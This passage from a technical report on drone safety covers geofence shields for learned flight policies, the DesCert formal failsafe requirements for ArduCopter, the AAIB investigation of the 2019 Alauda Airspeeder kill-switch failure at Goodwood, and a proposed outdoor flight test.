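The analysis led to a check, made before the filter takes over, that the aircraft is far enough from the geofence for the filter to prevent a breach. The delivery drone's shield needs the same check both at take-off and when a new shield replaces an old one. The analysis also led to a rule that the geofence may change only while the safety pilot is flying, with an immediate alert if the new fence is infeasible.

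If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that automatically hands control to the pilot. A delivery drone has no pilot on board, so its autopilot has to take over. Hobbs and colleagues also call for designers to set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, and to test the filter with a scripted controller as well as the neural network.

The analysis produced requirements but did not show that any aircraft meets them. It also assumed daylight, good weather and little other traffic, which are much easier conditions than a drone would face in a year of deliveries. The later F-16 flights used the X-62 VISTA, one of the two aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues had considered, but a human pilot took the place of the neural network.

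#### Writing fence responses for ArduCopter

In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) wrote formal requirements for a failsafe module for ArduCopter, ArduPilot's software for multirotors and helicopters. The module responds when the drone breaches its altitude limit, maximum range or polygon fence, loses satellite positioning or contact with the ground station, or runs low on battery. The work used a simulator, not a real drone.

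The original plan described each response separately. When Shankar and colleagues formalised it, they found that it did not specify what to do if several problems occurred together. A low battery had the highest priority and sent the drone home, but the drone could not fly home without satellite positioning. They added a state in which the drone lands immediately if the battery is low and positioning is lost. The plan had also given the three kinds of fence breach equal priority, so two programmers could have implemented different responses. The new requirements put altitude breaches first, then polygon breaches, then range breaches.

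These discoveries came from writing the rules precisely, before any flight. Software then checked properties such as "if the battery is below its threshold, the module is not in its normal state". None of the properties that Shankar and colleagues report checking this way concerned a fence breach, and they acknowledge they had not yet shown that their translation from requirements to the checked model was sound.

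The *DesCert* report prints a formula for the distance between two points that subtracts the squares of their coordinates, x₁² − x₂², instead of squaring the difference, (x₁ − x₂)². This may be a misprint that never reached the software. But if a monitor and its proof both used the wrong formula, the proof could succeed even though the monitor measured distances incorrectly.

### When the last safeguard fails

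A backup is useful only if it works after the main system fails. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes a drone, with no learned policy or shield, whose emergency cut-off looked independent but did not work when the crew needed it.

On 4 July 2019, a 95 kg quadcopter was flying in a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, the pilot lost control. A colleague operated the kill switch, but it failed to stop the motors. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace where aircraft wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses and 700 m outside its permitted area. No one was injured.

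The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, and it had worked in the check before take-off. However, its radio link ran only one way, so the crew could not detect a lost connection until they tried to use the switch. It also shared a box with the flight controller, so a single shock could have damaged both, and that box had been through a hard landing in another airframe the day before.

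The designers wired the switch so that the drone would keep flying if the switch lost power. They also programmed the flight controller to hold the last throttle setting if it lost the pilot's signal. At that setting, the drone climbed at about 2,000 feet a minute. It had no satellite receiver, so it could not follow a geofence or return home by itself. It also had no flight recorder, and the AAIB could not establish why the pilot had lost control.

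The safety distances were wrong too. The operator had calculated that the drone would land within 22 m if its motors stopped at a height of 20 m and a speed of 11 m/s. The calculation allowed no reaction time, and the drone reached 25 m/s during the display. At that speed it would have travelled 50 m, which is more than the 45 m buffer. The operator had also drawn the display area on a 2015 satellite image, but the aerodrome had since moved one edge of the runway by 15 m. A shield that worked perfectly but used the same speed limit and map would have had the same errors.

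A delivery drone's independent safeguard needs its own position sensor, power supply and means of ending the flight. It should be separate from the companion computer and exchange regular signals with the ground, so that failures can be detected at either end. Testers should disconnect each part in turn and confirm that the rest responds. A recorder should store the results even if the main battery fails.

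The safeguard's response to a failure should depend on what is below the drone. The AAIB concluded that the Airspeeder should have cut its motors automatically when it lost its radio link, because it was flying over an area that the organisers were supposed to keep clear. Over a street, cutting the motors could kill someone. The AAIB notes that even a blunt 5 kg object falling from about 3 m can be fatal. A delivery drone should therefore try a controlled landing or a parachute before simply stopping its motors.

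### The missing flight test

No published test appears to have used an automaton shield outdoors to enforce airspace limits on a learned policy. The most similar test flights each lack at least two of these elements.

| Flights | Airspace limit | Learned policy | Automaton shield | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forest flights by Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
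| Canyon flights at KTH | No | Yes | No | No |

These flights make it plausible that the parts would work together, but they do not measure how often the combination would fail. An automaton shield adds risks, such as a grid that is too coarse or a timer that goes out of sync with the traffic service's clock. More flights using a filter without an automaton cannot reveal these faults.

A first test would need only existing technology, namely a small quadrotor, a virtual zone over an empty field and a policy that keeps heading for the edge. Flying 300 approaches would take ten hours at two minutes each. If none ended in a breach, the results would support an upper limit of about 1% on the chance of a breach per approach for that drone in those conditions.
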